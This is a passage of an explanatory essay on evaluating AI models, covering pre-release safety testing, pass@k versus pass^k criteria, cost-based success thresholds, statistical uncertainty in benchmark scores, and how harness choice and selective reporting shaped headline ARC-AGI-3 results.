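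Developers mainly respond by testing often and taking precautions early. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend as well as the final result. It says automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, which is one reason it also uses experts. Outside testers can add another check, but they often have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

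Imprecise measurements make it hard to show that a model is safely below a threshold. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI doubles the pace of the company's AI progress. The Mythos 5.2 system card concluded that the model had not done this. According to Mowshowitz, METR had just estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times for a newer internal model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling, since the interval includes 2 and the two models have similar abilities.

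The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all, because its policy also counts acceleration the company expects from future models. It acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that it might do so again.

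## Choosing a criterion and reporting the result

Someone deciding whether to give a task to an AI model can choose a criterion by answering four questions in order:

1. Can anyone check whether an attempt succeeded, and what does the check cost? If the check is cheap and reliable, pass@k is a reasonable criterion. Otherwise the user depends on a single attempt, or on a majority vote if the task has a short answer and the model's mistakes vary.
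2. Can the model try again? The k in pass@k should be the number of attempts the user would really allow. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer has used its only attempt, so k is 1.
3. What does a failure cost if nobody notices it? This cost determines how high the success probability p has to be. If one failure in a series would be unacceptable, the criterion is pass^k, with k as the length of the series.
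4. Do failures repeat on the same tasks? If they do, more attempts are a waste of time, and the user needs to know which tasks the model can do, not just its average.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a success is worth B to the user and an undetected failure costs C. If the user relies on every result without checking it, the average gain per attempt is

gain = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

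p > C / (B + C)

The same rule balances false positives against false negatives in human testing. Here, B is the loss from not using a model that would have succeeded. If a success saves one hour and an undetected failure loses four, the probability of success, p, must be above 80 percent for using the model to be worthwhile. If a failure loses 99 hours, p must be above 99 percent, a level that is very hard to measure.

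A check lowers the threshold. Suppose it costs V, catches a share d of the failures and never rejects a success. A failure that the check catches costs the user only the time spent checking, so using the model is worthwhile when

p > (V + (1 − d)C) / (B + (1 − d)C)

With one hour saved by a success and four hours lost to an undetected failure, the thresholds are:

| Check | Share of failures caught | p must exceed |
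|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Ten minutes | 50% | 72% |
| Ten minutes | 90% | 40% |
| Ten minutes | 100% | 17% |
| 45 minutes | 100% | 75% |

With a perfect ten-minute check, a model is therefore worth using if it succeeds in more than one attempt in six. A perfect check that takes 45 minutes is hardly better than no check, because it uses up most of the hour the model saves.

Even when a model passes the 80 percent threshold, its results may still be worth checking. At p = 0.9, using every result unchecked saves an average of 30 minutes per attempt, and the perfect ten-minute check raises this to 44. The check is worthwhile until p reaches about 96 percent.

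These formulas assume that the user cares only about the average gain. A bank might refuse a small chance of a ruinous error even if the average gain were positive. The loss from a failure is also often uncertain. If it could be two to nine times the gain from a success, the threshold could be anywhere from 67 to 90 percent.

### When to stop retrying

With a perfect check, another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above V/B, which is one in six in the example. But each failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose a model's success probability p averages 50 percent across tasks and follows a Beta distribution with a + b = 1, so that p is close to 0 or 1 on many tasks. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 25 percent after one failure, 17 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three. A second attempt is therefore worthwhile, a third breaks even on average, and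 a fourth is not worthwhile. If p were 50 percent on every task, another attempt would always be worthwhile.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports two models' results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, so the extra attempts solved 93 percent of the remaining tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9 to 68.7 percent, so its extra attempts solved only 29 percent of the remaining tasks. If each attempt had had a 55.9 percent chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96 percent of them within four attempts. Most of its failures must therefore have been on tasks that it rarely or never solved.

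### Whether an ability can depend on costs

Deriving the threshold from the losses from failure gives a reason for choosing one value over another, which the 80 percent convention in literacy testing lacked. But the reason applies only to a particular use. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of completing a task. A user who loses four hours to each undetected failure needs 80 percent, while a user who loses one hour needs 50 percent. If the threshold defined ability, the same model under the same configuration could do the task for the second user but not for the first. It could also become able to do the task for the first user, without any change to the model, if that user bought insurance against its mistakes.

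How serious a failure would be may change what people mean by "can", but it doesn't change how often the model succeeds. One could argue that "can" already depends on the seriousness of failure in ordinary speech, since an inexperienced driver can cross an empty parking lot but not a crowded city. However, the city is harder to cross as well as more dangerous, so the example doesn't show that the seriousness of failure matters by itself.

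The objection is right about ability, but users can still use C/(B + C) to decide whether to rely on a model. The two users agree that p is 0.7 and disagree only about whether that is enough. A developer or tester who doesn't know how much harm a failure would do to readers should therefore publish the success rate, preferably with how it varies from task to task, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. Anyone who publishes a verdict based on an 80 percent threshold is in effect assuming that a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good.

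### How uncertain the estimates are

If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from 49 to 94 percent. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 71 to 87 percent. Both intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual textbook formula. Neither result shows whether p is above 80 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is above 80 percent takes at least 14 attempts, all successful.

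The textbook formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed success rate in place of p. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this formula gives zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, although the true success rate p may not be exactly 1 or 0.

Estimates of pass^k can be much less certain than estimates of the single-attempt success rate. If the probability of success on each attempt is 0.8, the observed success rate in ten attempts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The group formula's estimate of pass^8 from the same ten attempts has a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the true value is 17 percent. Averaging over many tasks reduces both errors.

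An average over many tasks is also uncertain because other tasks of the same kind may be easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: attempts at a task, tasks within an area of work, and areas of work. They illustrate the first two by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48 percent. Treating the 400 attempts as independent evidence about tasks of this kind gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95 percent interval of 43 to 53 percent. Allowing for the differences between tasks raises the standard error to 7.3 points and widens the interval to 34 to 63 percent.

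The smaller error would be about right for 400 different tasks with one attempt at each. If the tester cares only about these 20 tasks, for example because they are the 20 reports a company produces every month, the standard error is 2.0 points. Anyone who publishes an interval should therefore state whether it applies to the tasks in the test or to a wider group.

### More tasks or more attempts

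Suppose a tester can afford T attempts in total and divides them equally among M tasks drawn at random. The variance of the average success rate is

τ² / M + E[p(1 − p)] / T

where τ² is again the variance of p between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] the average randomness within them. The second term depends only on the total number of attempts, while the first shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For a fixed T, the average is therefore most precise with one attempt at each of T tasks, unless every task has the same p. More problems also helped more than more attempts in Yang's comparisons of pass@k.

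There are still reasons to repeat attempts. Single attempts can't show which tasks a model does reliably, and the group formulas for pass@k and pass^k need at least k attempts at each task. New tasks also cost money to write and check. If a new task costs R times as much as an attempt, the average is most precise for a given budget with about

√(R × E[p(1 − p)] / τ²)

attempts at each task. When p follows a Beta distribution, E[p(1 − p)]/τ² is equal to a + b. Suppose a new task costs as much as 50 attempts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a + b is 2 and the best number is ten attempts. For a nearly all-or-nothing model with a + b = 0.18, like GPT-6 Astra on the 507 office and customer-service tasks tested by Li and colleagues, it is three.

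Two models are easier to compare if they attempt the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu used those 507 tasks to compare a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. On the 104 booking tasks, its average rose from 53.4 to 62.7 percent. Each average has a standard error of more than 3 points. If the two averages came from different sets of tasks, the 9.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4.8 points and might be due to chance. Comparing the results task by task reduces the standard error of the gain to 1.1 points.

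The randomness of the attempts alone would produce almost exactly that 1.1 points, so the figure applies only to those 104 tasks. The observed success rate rose on 62 of them and fell on 24, which makes the gain on new booking tasks less certain.

Differences between areas of work add more uncertainty. The model gained 3.9 points on retail tasks, 14.5 on banking support, and an average of 9.0 across all five areas. The standard error of this average is about 0.5 points if we count only the randomness of the attempts. If we treat the five areas as a sample of the areas where companies might use the model, it is about 1.7 points.

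Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, each with its uncertainty. In their comparison, the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were both too small to distinguish from zero, so someone who saw only those scores could have concluded that the training had achieved nothing.

### One model with two headline scores

A confidence interval doesn't cover the effect of changing the configuration, which can be much larger than the interval. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3 percent with another, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. It scores them partly on how many actions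 they need compared with people, so the percentages aren't simply the share of games completed.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. From one step to the next, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the previous model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

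| Reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost $24,200 with the Standard harness and $4,100 with the adapter.

The adapter behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent preserves the model's own reasoning, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that every benchmark measures the technical set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize publishes both the Standard score and the adapter score because they have different uses. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions,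 and the adapter score is better for a customer who will use OpenAI's own features.

Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch table puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, a difference of 92 points, but only Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the difference is 55 points. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the two scores in one column.

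### What benchmark tables disclose

OpenAI discloses the change of harness in a footnote to its launch table. In another note, it says the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tested several effort settings and reported the best result. This favours lucky results. If six settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest would be almost 4 points too high on average. A developer can avoid this bias by using one set of tasks to choose the setting and another to measure the score it reports.

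The number of attempts is sometimes given in the text but not in the table. OpenAI describes SRE-Bench results for one attempt and for four, but its table has only the one-attempt results. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This is a pass^5 score, which is more demanding than the single-attempt scores in most launch tables.

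OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts OpenAI's model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but the comparison is hard to interpret. OpenAI's model ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. The OpenAI score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable scored about 60 percent on the 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by about 3 points. The missing tasks could therefore explain at most about half of the lead.

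Independent evaluators tend to describe the configuration more fully. ARC Prize labels its ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness and publishes each model's reasoning level and token limit, along with replays of the games. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), its report on an earlier OpenAI model, lists the number of samples per task, which was 6 in one configuration and 1,024 in the other. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average scores, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary if it repeated the test. METR, by contrast, publishes confidence intervals with its time horizons.

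### A complete claim

A complete claim names the tasks, the configuration, the number of attempts, the rule for selecting among them, the criterion and the interval. For an imaginary model, it might read:

> We drew 200 repair tasks at random from our 2026 records. Model X (version 3, harness Y, 100,000 tokens, temperature 1) attempted each task five times and, counting every attempt, had an average success rate of 62 percent (95 percent interval for tasks of this kind: 56 to 68 percent).

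If the criterion were pass@5, the sentence would also have to explain what checked the repairs and how often the check was wrong.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's account contains enough detail to rewrite most of this:

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, on a measure that accounts for the number of actions. This score came from one run at high reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter harness. It was the best result from six effort settings, whose scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7 percent.

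The rewritten claim still has no confidence interval, because the range across effort settings doesn't show how much the score would vary between runs at the same setting. Repeating the run at high effort would measure that variation for these games. An interval for unfamiliar games in general would also have to account for differences between games.
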